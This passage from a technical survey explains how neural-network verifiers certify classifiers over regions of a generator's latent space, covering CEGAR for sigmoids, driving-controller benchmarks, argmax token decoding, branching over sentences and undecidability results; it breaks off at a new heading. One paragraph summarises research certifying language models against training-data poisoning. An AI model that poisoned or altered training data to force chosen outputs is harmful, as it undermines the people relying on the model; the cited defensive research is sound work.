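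The alternative is to keep the curve and enclose it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, devotes a chapter to certifying classifiers against real-world distribution shifts, and treats S-shaped activations with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. The general scheme has four steps:

1. Replace each curve with a looser piecewise-linear enclosure.
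2. Ask a solver to prove the property for the looser network. A proof also holds for the real one.
3. If the solver returns a counterexample, run it through the real network. If it fails there too, the property is false.
4. Otherwise, tighten the enclosure where the counterexample departed from the curve, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the input to the sigmoid that produces a pixel lies between 0 and 4, so that the output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. A straight line between the end points is a valid lower bound. At an input of 2, the line gives 0.741 while the true value is 0.881, so the solver may return a counterexample in which the pixel is 0.75, which is impossible at that input. Replacing the line with two shorter ones that meet on the curve at 2 removes this counterexample and reduces the largest gap from 0.14 to 0.04. Each refinement adds pieces for the solver to consider, so it is better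 to refine only where a false counterexample appears. Robey measured solving times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the framework with PRIMA, an earlier verifier.

S-shaped outputs are less of an obstacle now. The digit benchmark that six tools fully solved in 2026 includes sigmoid units, and α,β-CROWN can apply branch and bound to S-shaped functions as well as to ReLUs.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

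Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid the decoder's curvature and most of the computation it adds to verification. They divide the classifier into early layers, which turn a picture into a vector of features, and a short task head, which turns the features into a label. To the early layers they attach a second branch, an invertible encoding head that maps features to latent vectors. The verifier takes a region *Z* in this latent space and sends it back through the inverse of the encoding head, then forward through the task head. They still train a decoder, but use it only to shape the latent space and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

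They tested the idea on a gender classifier for 64 by 64 pixel faces, using 100 segments between views of a head facing opposite ways. For comparison, they ran the usual chain of decoder and classifier with three different decoders.

| Path that the verifier analyses | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, then classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
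| Deeper decoder, then classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder, then classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Inverse head with 32 dimensions, then task head | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Inverse head with 392 dimensions, then task head | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The number of proofs for one classifier ranges from 0 to 99, depending on the generator. The zero is explained by the amount of computation the largest decoder required, which left 58 segments undecided. Computation can't explain why one run produced 39 refutations and another produced one, because every segment in both runs was decided. Changing the generator changed which pictures or features the segments contained, and so changed whether the property was true. A robustness percentage therefore means little unless the generator is reported with it.

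Their construction would also let an operator check whether the certificate covers each new photograph as it arrives. If the photograph's features map into *Z*, the certificate applies to the photograph itself, because the inverse head recovers those features exactly (apart from rounding). With a decoder-based certificate, the same check would show only that the photograph's reconstruction is covered.

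The drawback is that *Z* can also contain latent points whose features no photograph produces. Only 34% of the counterexamples found for faces still fooled the classifier after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short local search starting from the failed ones raised these shares to 100% for faces and 92% for traffic signs. The method also needs access to the classifier's internal layers, and sometimes the classifier has to be trained together with the encoding head.

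### Generators joined to driving networks

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the decoder in the proof and use polytopes as regions. Their framework, SEVIN, takes frames from the front camera of a simulated car, reduced to 80 by 64 grey pixels. A variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder trained to make its codes follow a chosen probability distribution, compresses each frame to eight numbers. SEVIN then works as follows:

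1. Group the codes by steering action, for example all actions between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. Sample codes from a group, staying within two standard deviations of its mean, and take their convex hull.
3. If borderline cases matter, enlarge the hull by a small radius.
4. Join the decoder to the steering network, and use α,β-CROWN to check that the steering stays in the group's range over the whole hull.

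Parameshwaran and Wang checked five properties of two steering networks, and all ten checks succeeded, each in under a second. They then retrained the autoencoder on frames with altered brightness or added motion blur, and 45 of 50 checks succeeded. Their tables mark a success as "SAT", for "satisfied", but in the competition's convention "sat" means that a counterexample exists, so a careless reader could mistake these successes for failures.

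Checking steering rules directly on pixels took roughly seven to eleven times as long. But the two methods cover different sets of pictures, so the times are for proving different claims.

The weakest step is the label of the hull. Points between the corners can belong to a different steering group from the corners, although Parameshwaran and Wang argue otherwise. For example, the codes for gentle right turns could form a ring around the codes for a straight road, and the hull would then include the straight road. The formula that defines a group also selects frames by the steering network's own output, so frames that the network gets wrong end up in the wrong group, or in none. Selecting by the actions that the simulator's autopilot recorded for every frame would avoid this.

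A conditional generator reduces the labelling problem, because some of its inputs specify what the picture should show. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark called cGAN that uses one. Its generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the camera's view. A second network, the discriminator, scores how real the picture looks and estimates the distance. The region is a small box around chosen values of the five inputs, and the property to verify is that the estimated distance stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

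The 2026 competition used 8 of these joined networks in 21 problems, and 11 of the 13 tools entered. The pictures are 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some are vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The time limits total six hours, an average of about 17 minutes per problem. With only five inputs, a verifier can split the region with fairly little computation, so most of the difficulty comes from the size and variety of the layers.

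A proof on this benchmark shows that the discriminator's estimate matches the distance requested from the generator, but not that the picture contains a car at that distance, because the two networks were trained together and could make the same error. Another benchmark in the competition joins a conditional generator to a separate controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Two of the inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, so the region has a physical meaning that an engineer can check.

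### What lies outside the certificate

These proofs concern generated pictures, while cars encounter real ones. As an extreme example, a decoder that returned the same picture for every *z* would give a perfect certificate to any classifier that is right on that picture. Hanspal and Lomuscio describe a milder version of this problem, in which the decoder cannot produce some attribute's variations, so the classifier wrongly appears to be unaffected by them.

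The objection limits what the certificate covers, but the claim about *G*, *Z* and *f* is still exact, and anyone who has all three can test it by decoding points and running the classifier. A certificate for small pixel changes also depends on a chosen set, which excludes rain and turned heads. Yuan and colleagues make the related point that no verification tool offers assurance about changes outside its specification. Whether *Z* is a good specification is a separate question that ordinary measurements can help answer.

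The largest omission is real inputs that the decoder cannot produce. SEVIN's decoder has 8 inputs and 5,120 outputs, so its pictures form a surface of at most eight dimensions in a 5,120-dimensional space. A camera frame with a little sensor noise will almost never lie exactly on that surface. Parameshwaran and Wang still treat the worst steering value over the decoded pictures as if it were the worst over the original frames.

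The omission can be measured with real inputs that the region should cover and that were not used in training. For each input, a search of *Z* looks for the point whose output is closest. The measure is the share of inputs for which the search finds an output within some distance *r* in every pixel. Because the search may miss the closest point, this share is a lower bound. The proof can then allow for the distance by covering *f*(*G*(*z*) + *e*) for every *z* in *Z* and every change *e* of at most *r* in each pixel. This brings back thousands of input dimensions, so it is practical only when *r* is small or the classifier is easy to verify. For a segment, Hanspal and Lomuscio use a check that needs no decoding and takes less computation. They encode pictures of the intermediate poses and measure how far the codes lie from the segment.

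Reconstruction error, such as the lost stubble in the earlier example, needs its own measurement. SEVIN assumes that the steering network gives nearly the same output on a frame and on its reconstruction, and aims for a difference of about 1%. Anyone using the certificate should measure this difference on held-out frames and check the worst cases, which an average can hide. If the difference never exceeds 0.004, proving that steering stays between 0.104 and 0.396 on the reconstructions also proves that it stays between 0.1 and 0.4 on the original frames. Measurements can support this limit only statistically. If 3,000 independent frames from the conditions of use all stay within it, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of such frames exceed it.

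Finally, the true label can change inside the region, as when a handwritten 6 is rotated far enough to become a 9. Researchers can check for this by decoding a sample of points and having people label the results without knowing the expected answer. Uniform sampling can miss small areas where the label changes, so the sample should include the ends of a segment, the corners of a box and the midpoints between distant corners of a polytope. For a change such as rotation, the region should stop short of the angle at which people start to disagree about the label.

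## Why choosing a single token makes the bounds loose

As the latent vector moves, an image decoder's output changes gradually, but a text decoder's output stays the same until the decoder replaces a whole word at once. A verifier can still compute sound bounds across such a replacement, but they are often too loose to prove anything.

### Gradual scores and sudden choices

In each step of greedy decoding, the decoder's layers turn *z* into one logit per token, and argmax returns the index of the largest logit. A lookup table then returns that token's embedding, which goes to the classifier.

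*BOReFT* (Agarwal, Angell and colleagues, 2026) steers a language model with a short vector called a code and searches a box of codes for good outputs. The paper explains that the logits are continuous functions of the code, because every operation after the code enters the model is continuous, but the greedy output is piecewise constant. The box divides into regions where all codes produce the same text, and two logits tie wherever two regions meet. In searches for a hidden word, 48% of the proposed codes decoded to a word that had already come up in the same run. Some of this repetition occurs because the search returns to promising areas, so the figure does not measure the size of the regions.

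Each token's region is convex if the logits are linear in *z*. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a linear map and a constant shift to turn *z* into a vector *e* for each position in a prompt, then pick the token whose embedding *v* is nearest to *e*. The squared distance is |*e*|² − 2*e*·*v* + |*v*|², and the first term is the same for every token. The nearest token is therefore the one with the largest score *e*·*v* − |*v*|²/2, which changes linearly with *z*. Any two tokens tie on a flat boundary, so each token's region is convex. In a ReLU decoder, the logits are only piecewise linear, so a token's region can be bent or consist of several separate parts.

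### What a jump rules out

Suppose the latent vector is a single number *z* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the decoder has to complete "The film was …" with one of three words. Their logits are:

- good: *z*
- fine: 1 − *z*
- poor: 0.45

The decoder writes "fine" when *z* is below 0.5 and "good" when it is above. At exactly 0.5 the two words tie. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that tied top-scoring tokens are equally optimal and that greedy decoding picks one of them. The choice depends on the implementation. For example, Agarwal and colleagues break ties by a fixed order of the vocabulary.

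Let the embedding of "good" be (1, 0) and that of "fine" be (0, 1), so they are √2, or about 1.41, apart. Moving *z* from 0.499 to 0.501 moves the output by 1.41, which is 707 times as far as *z* moved. Moving it from 0.499999 to 0.500001 gives a ratio of about 707,000. The ratio has no upper limit, so the decoder has no finite Lipschitz constant on any region that contains this tie. Jordan and Dimakis's bound allows a certificate that divides a safe distance in output space by the Lipschitz constant, but such a certificate is useless when that constant is infinite.

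Bound propagation needs only a sound rule for each operation, not a Lipschitz constant. Albarghouthi explains that such rules compose, so applying one after another gives a sound result for the whole network. Handling the jump at argmax therefore requires only a sound rule for argmax.

### Listing the tokens that could win

The verifier keeps every token that its bounds cannot exclude. Given a lower and an upper bound on each logit over the whole of *Z*, it finds the largest lower bound, *L*, and discards every token whose upper bound is below *L*. This never discards a possible winner. If a token wins at some *z*, its logit there is at least as large as every other logit, so its upper bound is at least *L*. The rule also keeps tokens whose upper bound equals *L*, so it is sound for every way of breaking ties.

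Engineers already use this idea for controllers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin et al., 2020) analyses an aircraft collision-avoidance system that picks one of five turn commands every second, and carries forward every command the system may choose. The command also helps to determine which of 45 networks runs next, much as a chosen token affects the next decoding step. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) joins an image generator to a controller and uses a verifier to find the actions possible in each small cell of the system's states. The action there is chosen after the generator has run, whereas in text the tokens are chosen inside the generator, and the verifier has to pass the list of possible tokens on to the classifier. Any token wrongly included in that list can make the proof fail.

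### A word that never wins but stays on the list

In the example, the logits of "good" and "fine" lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the logit of "poor" is exactly 0.45. The largest lower bound is 0.45, so the rule keeps all three words. Suppose we want to prove that the classifier labels the review as positive. The verifier has to check "The film was poor", which the classifier correctly labels as negative, so the proof fails.

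But the decoder never writes "poor". The logits of "good" and "fine" always add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more.

Bounding the differences between logits is more precise than bounding each logit separately, because it accounts for their shared dependence on *z*, but here it still fails to rule out "poor". The logit of "poor" minus that of "good" is 0.45 − *z*, which ranges from −0.15 to 0.05 and is positive when *z* is below 0.45. The logit of "poor" minus that of "fine" is *z* − 0.55, which has the same range and is positive when *z* is above 0.55. Both ranges are exact, but each includes positive values, so neither comparison alone excludes "poor". "Poor" could be chosen only if both differences were at least zero at the same *z*. They always add up to −0.1, so at least one is negative and "poor" is never chosen.

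A linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear constraints, can combine comparisons in this way. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, used one to look for tokens that a model can never choose, whatever its input. The last layer gives token *i* the logit *w*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ, where *x* is the vector from the layer before. For a token *t*, the program looks for a single *x* that satisfies

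(*w*ᵢ − *w*ₜ)·*x* + (*b*ᵢ − *b*ₜ) < 0

for every other token *i*. If there is no such *x*, token *t* can never come out strictly ahead. In models without the constants *b*, this happens when the token's weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others. "Poor" is a simple case with constants. Averaging the formulas for "good" and "fine" gives a weight of 0 and a constant of 0.5, while "poor" has the same weight and a constant of only 0.45.

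Tokens like this are rare in practice. Grivas and colleagues tested 7 language models and 143 translation models and found such tokens in only 13 of the translation models. Most were infrequent, noisy vocabulary entries. But a certificate only has to exclude tokens that cannot win within *Z*, and there should be far more of those when *Z* is small. The same program can find them if *x* is restricted to a set that contains every vector *Z* can produce. If that set is too large, the program may keep a token that cannot win within *Z*, but it will not discard one that can.

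The program was slow for more than 1,000 tokens, and translation models often have about 30,000, so Grivas and colleagues ran a quick search first and used the program only for the tokens the search left unsettled. A verifier can save computation similarly by discarding most tokens with interval bounds, decoding a sample of points from *Z* to find tokens that must stay, and running the program only on the rest. An exact encoding of the decoder and its argmax as an integer program would exclude "poor" without a separate test.

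Splitting the region at *z* = 0.5 also lets interval bounds exclude "poor" from both halves, because the logit of "fine" is at least 0.5 for *z* between 0.4 and 0.5, and the logit of "good" is at least 0.5 for *z* between 0.5 and 0.6. But any piece that contains the tie at 0.5 keeps both "good" and "fine", however short it is.

### A list, a hull or a box

With only two words left, the verifier can get an exact result by running the classifier on each. Over several decoding steps the number of combinations can grow quickly, so a verifier might instead enclose the words in a single region of embedding space. The smallest box around (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the square in which both coordinates range from 0 to 1. The convex hull is the line segment between the two points.

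The choice of region affects what the verifier can prove. The table gives the lowest score over each set for each of two possible classifiers, which return the correct label when their score is positive.

| Set passed to the classifier | Lowest value of *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Lowest value of \|*x*₁ − *x*₂\| − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The two words | 1 | 0.5 |
| Their convex hull | 1 | −0.5 |
| Their box | 0 | −0.5 |

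The first score equals 1 everywhere on the line between the words, so the hull is enough to prove the property. The box is not, because it includes the corner (0, 0), which takes the lower value of each coordinate from a different word. The number of such extra corners grows with the dimension. If two embeddings differ in all of 1,024 coordinates, the box around them has 2<sup>1024</sup> corners, and only two of them are word embeddings.

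Casadio and colleagues use boxes around groups of sentence embeddings because computing a precise hull is infeasible in many dimensions, and they rotate the boxes to fit the points more closely. Around the embeddings of two words, a suitably rotated box shrinks to the line segment between them. For a longer list of candidate tokens, the verifier can avoid computing the hull's faces by taking one non-negative weight per token as input, requiring the weights to add up to 1, and using a linear layer to compute the weighted average of the embeddings.

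A more precise convex region does not help with the second score. A small ReLU network can compute this score, since |*x*₁ − *x*₂| equals max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) + max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both words score 0.5 and pass. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), scores −0.5 and fails, even though no word has that embedding. Every convex region that contains both words also contains this midpoint, so we cannot prove the property using any convex region.

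Splitting the path into short stretches solved the same problem for the turning head, but splitting the range of *z* doesn't solve it here. Even a piece from 0.499 to 0.501 produces both words, which are as far apart as before, so their hull still contains the failing midpoint. A verifier that splits only the latent region and encloses the candidates in a convex set would never finish the proof. It has to split by token, treating "good" and "fine" as separate cases.

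How often real classifiers fail at points between words has to be measured, but ordinary training gives little reason to expect them to behave well there. Training only on real text provides no labels for points halfway between two words. Casadio and colleagues point out that every point in image space is a valid image, while usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences. Methods that deliberately feed the classifier mixtures of tokens also have to deal with these points.

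### Why rounded pixels cause less trouble

Saved images also have jumps, because most image formats store each pixel value as one of 256 whole numbers. A saved picture is therefore a piecewise constant function of *z* and has no finite Lipschitz constant either. Yuan and colleagues ignore this rounding and treat pixel values as real numbers between 0 and 1, as most neural network software does.

Their omission of rounding is easy to repair. Neighbouring brightness levels are about 0.004 (1/255) apart, so rounding changes a pixel by at most about 0.002. A verifier can cover the saved picture by widening the bounds on each pixel by that much. The wider bounds admit only pictures that are almost identical to real ones, and a classifier with a reasonable margin should usually label those correctly. With text, filling the gap between "good" and "fine" adds points as far as 0.71 from the nearest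 word. The bounds become loose because the jump between words is large compared with the change in input that the classifier can tolerate.

### Near-ties in deployed models

Near-ties between tokens are common enough to change what deployed models write. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of prompts processed together). The outputs can differ because rounding errors reverse the order of the top two tokens. In reasoning models, those two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

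*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit number formats. The numerical error inside the model was about the same at steps where the outputs agreed as at steps where they diverged. The two groups differed in the gap between the top two logits, which averaged 2.69 where the outputs agreed, about 260 times the average where they diverged.

A proof about exact real numbers can therefore exclude a token that the deployed model chooses. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the typical difference in a logit between the two formats was about 0.026. At *z* = 0.5, errors of that size could raise "poor" from 0.45 to 0.476 and lower both "good" and "fine" from 0.5 to 0.474, so the decoder would write "poor". A large classifier margin on "good" and "fine" would give no protection, because the classifier would receive "poor" instead.

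The remedy is for the verifier to keep every token whose upper bound is at least *L* − 2η, where η is the most that any computed logit can differ from its exact value. The factor of 2 is needed because one logit may be too high while another is too low. For a strict proof, η must be a proven maximum rather than a typical value like 0.026.

Training can widen the gaps between logits only to some extent. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes a training penalty for gaps smaller than twice the measured noise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced token changes caused by batch size by 35%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes had a median gap of 0.125, the same as without the penalty, so a certificate for the retrained model would still have to include the allowance for rounding.

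### Is text an easy extension of GCert?

Yuan and colleagues say that GCert, their method for certifying image classifiers along directions in latent space, extends easily to text. They reason that GCert does not depend on how the generative model works, so a user only has to supply one that generates text. They evaluated GCert on five datasets, all of images, and did not test it on text.

The text generator they cite comes from *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017). It encodes a sentence as a latent vector, then decodes the vector with a recurrent network, one token at a time. In their theoretical analysis, Zhao and colleagues define the output as the most probable sentence, which is an argmax. They train for a smoother latent space, which may make neighbouring sentences more alike, but the output still jumps from one sentence to another because text is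 discrete.

Those jumps conflict with GCert's continuity requirement, which sets an upper and a lower limit on the distance between two outputs. The upper limit fails at a tie, where the output changes much more than *z* does. The lower limit fails inside a region, where different values of *z* give the same word. For example, *z* = 0.42 and *z* = 0.45 both give "fine", so the distance between the outputs is zero under any measure of distance between words. Yuan and colleagues rely on both limits when they argue that a segment contains every intended change and no others.

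Measuring the constant *C* in that requirement might not reveal the problem. Yuan and colleagues used 10,000 inputs to estimate values between 2 and 5 for their image generators. A similar test on a text decoder would also return a finite number, but it would depend on how close the sampled points were to a tie.

GCert's search for directions fails too, because every entry of the decoder's Jacobian is zero inside a region. The continuity proof has the same weakness, because it measures the distance between two outputs by adding up the rate of change along a path. From *z* = 0.4 to *z* = 0.6 the total is zero, yet the word changes from "fine" to "good". One could use the Jacobian of the logits instead, but a direction that changes the logits quickly may not change the winning token.

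GCert's use of line segments also works for text. An exact method such as ExactLine can calculate where the highest-scoring token changes along the segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for the aircraft advice, where the chosen advice was the final output. In the example, the method cuts the segment at *z* = 0.5 and finds "fine" on one half and "good" on the other. It does not list "poor" because it follows the segment exactly, without using a hull or a box.

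GCert's verification step therefore extends to text for a single token on a given segment, and it can be exact. The claim about *f*(*G*(*z*)) does not depend on continuity. The user still needs another way to choose the segment and other evidence that it contains the intended rephrasings. If the decoder produces a second token, the verifier has to continue separately from each half of the segment, because "fine" and "good" give the next step different inputs.

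## Decoding a whole sentence: feedback, length and random sampling

A text decoder takes each chosen token as part of the input for choosing the next. To analyse a whole sentence, a verifier unrolls the decoder into one long network with a copy of the decoding step for each token. A step with 10,000 ReLUs becomes a network with 200,000 for a sentence of 20 tokens. That is about the size of the largest image network in Hanspal and Lomuscio's comparison, on which no proof succeeded. Feedback also adds a difficulty that image decoders don't have, because one uncertain token affects the input to every later step.

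### Two steps with numbers

In the example of "The film was …", the decoder writes "fine" when *z* is below 0.5 and "good" when it is above, and an exact method can exclude "poor". Suppose the decoder then chooses one of three continuations, whose logits depend on the embedding (*x*₁, *x*₂) of the first word:

- fun: *x*₁
- overall: *x*₂
- until: 0.6

"Good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "fine" has (0, 1), so the decoder outputs either "good fun" or "fine overall". It never outputs "until", which would probably begin a complaint.

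The verifier can continue separately from each first word, or it can merge the two into their convex hull and continue once.

| Input to the second step | Logit of "fun" | Logit of "overall" | Logit of "until" | Words that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | fun |
| "fine" | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | overall |
| Hull of both words | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 | all three |

A linear program could exclude "poor" in the first step because "poor" did not have the highest score at any *z*. It cannot exclude "until" from the merged set, because "until" has the highest score at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), where the other two words score only 0.5. The decoder never receives that point, but a verifier that has merged the words must allow for it, so tighter bounds in the second step would not help.

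Merging also discards the information about which words occur together. With two candidates for the first word and three for the second, the verifier has to consider six combinations, although the decoder produces only two of them. The third step then receives a hull that includes "until", which widens that step's logit bounds further and may keep more words as candidates.

Separate branches avoid these errors, and each branch can also keep only the part of *Z* that leads to it. Suppose the logit of "until" were 1.45 − *z*. Its maximum over the whole region is 1.05, which is higher than the logit of 1 that "fun" has after "good". But the decoder writes "good" only when *z* is at least 0.5, where the logit of "until" is at most 0.95, so the verifier can discard "until" from that branch.

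The drawback is the number of branches. If three tokens survive at each of 20 steps, there are 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. A classifier that handles 1,000 sentences per second would need about 40 days to check them all, compared with about a minute for 10 steps.

The actual number of sentences may be far smaller. On a line segment, it is at most one more than the number of points where a chosen token changes. A verifier benefits from this only if it tracks the conditions on *z* along each branch and drops a branch when no *z* satisfies them all. It can also merge some branches and keep others separate.

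Checking one particular sentence involves no branching. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that an algorithm can always decide whether a token-by-token generator can output a given string, by checking each token against the ones before it. For a latent region, the verifier can fix the tokens of a worrying sentence and check whether a single *z* gives each one the highest score at its step. The verifier then has one problem to solve instead of billions, though that problem is still hard for a large decoder.

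### Certifying each token separately

Changing one token alters the distribution of every later token, so a certificate for each token is unsound if it assumes that the earlier tokens stay fixed when they can change. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain this in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* for a different setting, where an attacker who alters part of a model's training data may be able to change the earlier tokens. Moving *z* within a latent region can also change them, so the same problem arises here.

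They solve this by certifying the positions in order and using the weakest certificate for the whole text. This is sound because the first token to change still follows the original text, so its certificate applies. In one experiment, they divided the training data into 20 parts, trained a copy of the language model OLMo-1B on each part, and had the copies vote on every token. One altered training example can change the vote of only one copy, so a token is safe from *k* alterations if it leads by at least 2*k* + 1 votes. With this basic scheme, the certificates covered an average of 6.1 tokens against one altered example and 0.5 tokens against nine.

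The same procedure helps with a latent region. As long as the bounds leave only one candidate at each step, every *z* in the region gives the same beginning, and the verifier doesn't have to branch. If this holds to the end of the sentence, running the classifier once completes the proof.

Ghitu and Wicker also certify a weaker property, that the attacker cannot force a particular harmful response. For the same model, these certificates covered an average of 20.8 tokens against one altered example and 9.2 against nine. They can cover more tokens because a harmless change of wording no longer counts as a failure. A classifier certificate has the same advantage, since "good fun" and "fine overall" can share a label. However, it must cover every sentence the decoder can produce from the region, whereas these certificates each rule out one harmful wording.

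### Sentences of different lengths

A decoder ends a sentence by choosing a special end token. If the end token is one of several candidates, that branch stops while the others continue, which reduces the number of possible sequences. If the three candidates at each of 20 steps are the end token and two words, there are at most 2<sup>21</sup> − 1, or about 2.1 million, outputs, compared with 3.5 billion if all three were words.

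The classifier must now be right on inputs of different lengths, and merging those inputs can make a proof fail. Suppose a classifier gives each word a score and labels a review positive if the average exceeds 0.28. One branch has four words with a total score of 1.2, and another has five words with a total of 2. Their averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so the classifier labels both positive. A verifier that merges the branches keeps only the ranges, with a total between 1.2 and 2 and a length of 4 or 5. The best lower bound it can then prove for the average is 1.2/5 = 0.24, which is below the threshold, so the proof fails.

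Many classifiers fill short inputs with padding tokens and use a mask to ignore them. In a merged branch, a position could be partly a word and partly padding, with a mask that is neither on nor off. Bounding the classifier once for each possible length is simpler.

Some branches may never stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues constructed a recurrent network in which the end token always has the lowest logit (*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, 2020). Greedy decoding of this network runs forever, but sampling from all the tokens stops with probability 1. The network's hidden values are bounded, so the end token's probability never falls below some positive number ξ. The chance of still running after *t* steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)<sup>*t*</sup>, which shrinks to zero.

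*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformer language models also stop with probability 1 under this kind of sampling, but a recurrent network with ReLUs may not. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of stopping is 0.5 at the first step, 0.27 at the second and 0.12 at the third, then falls so quickly that the network runs forever with probability about 0.3. Even stopping with probability 1 doesn't guarantee a maximum length that a verifier could use.

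A model proposed by Welleck and colleagues provides a length limit under greedy decoding. The probability of its end token is 1 minus a product that gains a factor of at most 1 − ε at each step. With ε = 0.01, the product falls below one half after 69 factors. The end token is then more likely than all the other tokens together, so greedy decoding must choose it. This limit follows from the architecture and holds for every *z*.

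Most systems cap the length of a response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, which is to count a response as complete if it reaches the maximum length without an end token. The certificate then has to cover fragments such as "The film was good until the", and someone has to decide how the classifier should label them.

### What a length cap changes

Without a cap on text length, no algorithm can settle the claim for every decoder, because a decoder can carry out an arbitrary computation while it writes, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary computation ever stops.

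Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, made this connection for recurrent networks with ReLUs. Their network simulates a Turing machine in its hidden values and can output only the letter "a" or the end token. The logit of the end token stays below that of "a" while the machine is running, and begins to catch up once the machine stops. They used this construction to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary recurrent ReLU network gives some string a probability above a given limit.

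The same construction applies to greedy decoding. If the machine stops after *T* steps, the end token scores higher than "a" once the network has taken more than 3*T* + 5 steps. If the machine never stops, the decoder keeps producing "a" forever. If the classifier mislabels every string of "a"s, the system produces a mislabelled sentence exactly when the machine stops. The problem is therefore undecidable even when *Z* is a single point.

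This network stores fractions with unlimited precision, which real decoders don't. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with *D* hidden values of *k* bits each has at most 2<sup>*kD*</sup> states. Under greedy decoding, such a network must either stop or repeat a state and then loop forever, so the problem becomes decidable. However, 500 values of 16 bits each allow 2<sup>8000</sup> states.

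Transformers can use the text they have written as memory. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that a transformer choosing each token by argmax can simulate any Turing machine. Earlier proofs required an unrealistic form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions. Their proof uses ordinary softmax attention, but scales the scores by the logarithm of the text's length and adds information about the relative positions of tokens.

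Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove a similar result for the downloadable model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct. They use a simple universal computer with 1,857 rules, which repeatedly reads two symbols from the front of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end and moves forward by one. With a suitable system prompt, greedy decoding followed every rule correctly, which is enough to run any program. The setup needs an outer loop that moves the model's window along a string of unlimited length. An ordinary chatbot that stops when its context window is full lacks this loop.

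These theorems rule out a method that works for every decoder, but someone could still prove the claim for a particular decoder, such as one that always stops within 69 steps.

A length cap makes the number of possible outputs finite. In principle, a verifier could then list every sequence, check whether any *z* in *Z* produces it, and run the classifier on those that can be produced. For a ReLU decoder and a box or polytope, it can do each check by solving finitely many linear programs. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a cap of 100 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> sequences, which is too many to list.

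Cleverer methods avoid most of this work on many problems, but probably not on all. Suppose *z* encodes a proposed solution to a puzzle, and the decoder checks it and writes "yes" or "no". Proving that no *z* gives "yes" means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Short outputs are long enough for such computations. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens roughly proportional to *t* plus the length of the input.

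Chen and colleagues prove that finding a recurrent network's most probable string is NP-complete when the string's length is limited to a polynomial in the network's size. No known method quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, although a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

The classifier is hard to analyse even without a decoder. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether a given transformer encoder, the type of network many text classifiers use, accepts any text at all. The question is undecidable for a class of encoders that theorists commonly study. If the text is limited to *n* tokens, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against *n*. Measured against the number of binary digits in *n*, it is NEXPTIME-complete, which is far harder, because 20 digits can specify a limit of a million tokens.

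Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the same question is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers without a length limit. Under standard assumptions, this means deciding it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can also have a length doubly exponential in the transformer's size. A length limit excludes counterexamples that long, which no user could type.

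These are all worst cases, and the proofs use networks designed to be difficult. A trained decoder may produce only a handful of sentences on a small region. The theorems can't be used to predict whether it will, so the practical test is to run the verifier and count the branches.

### Sampling makes every string possible

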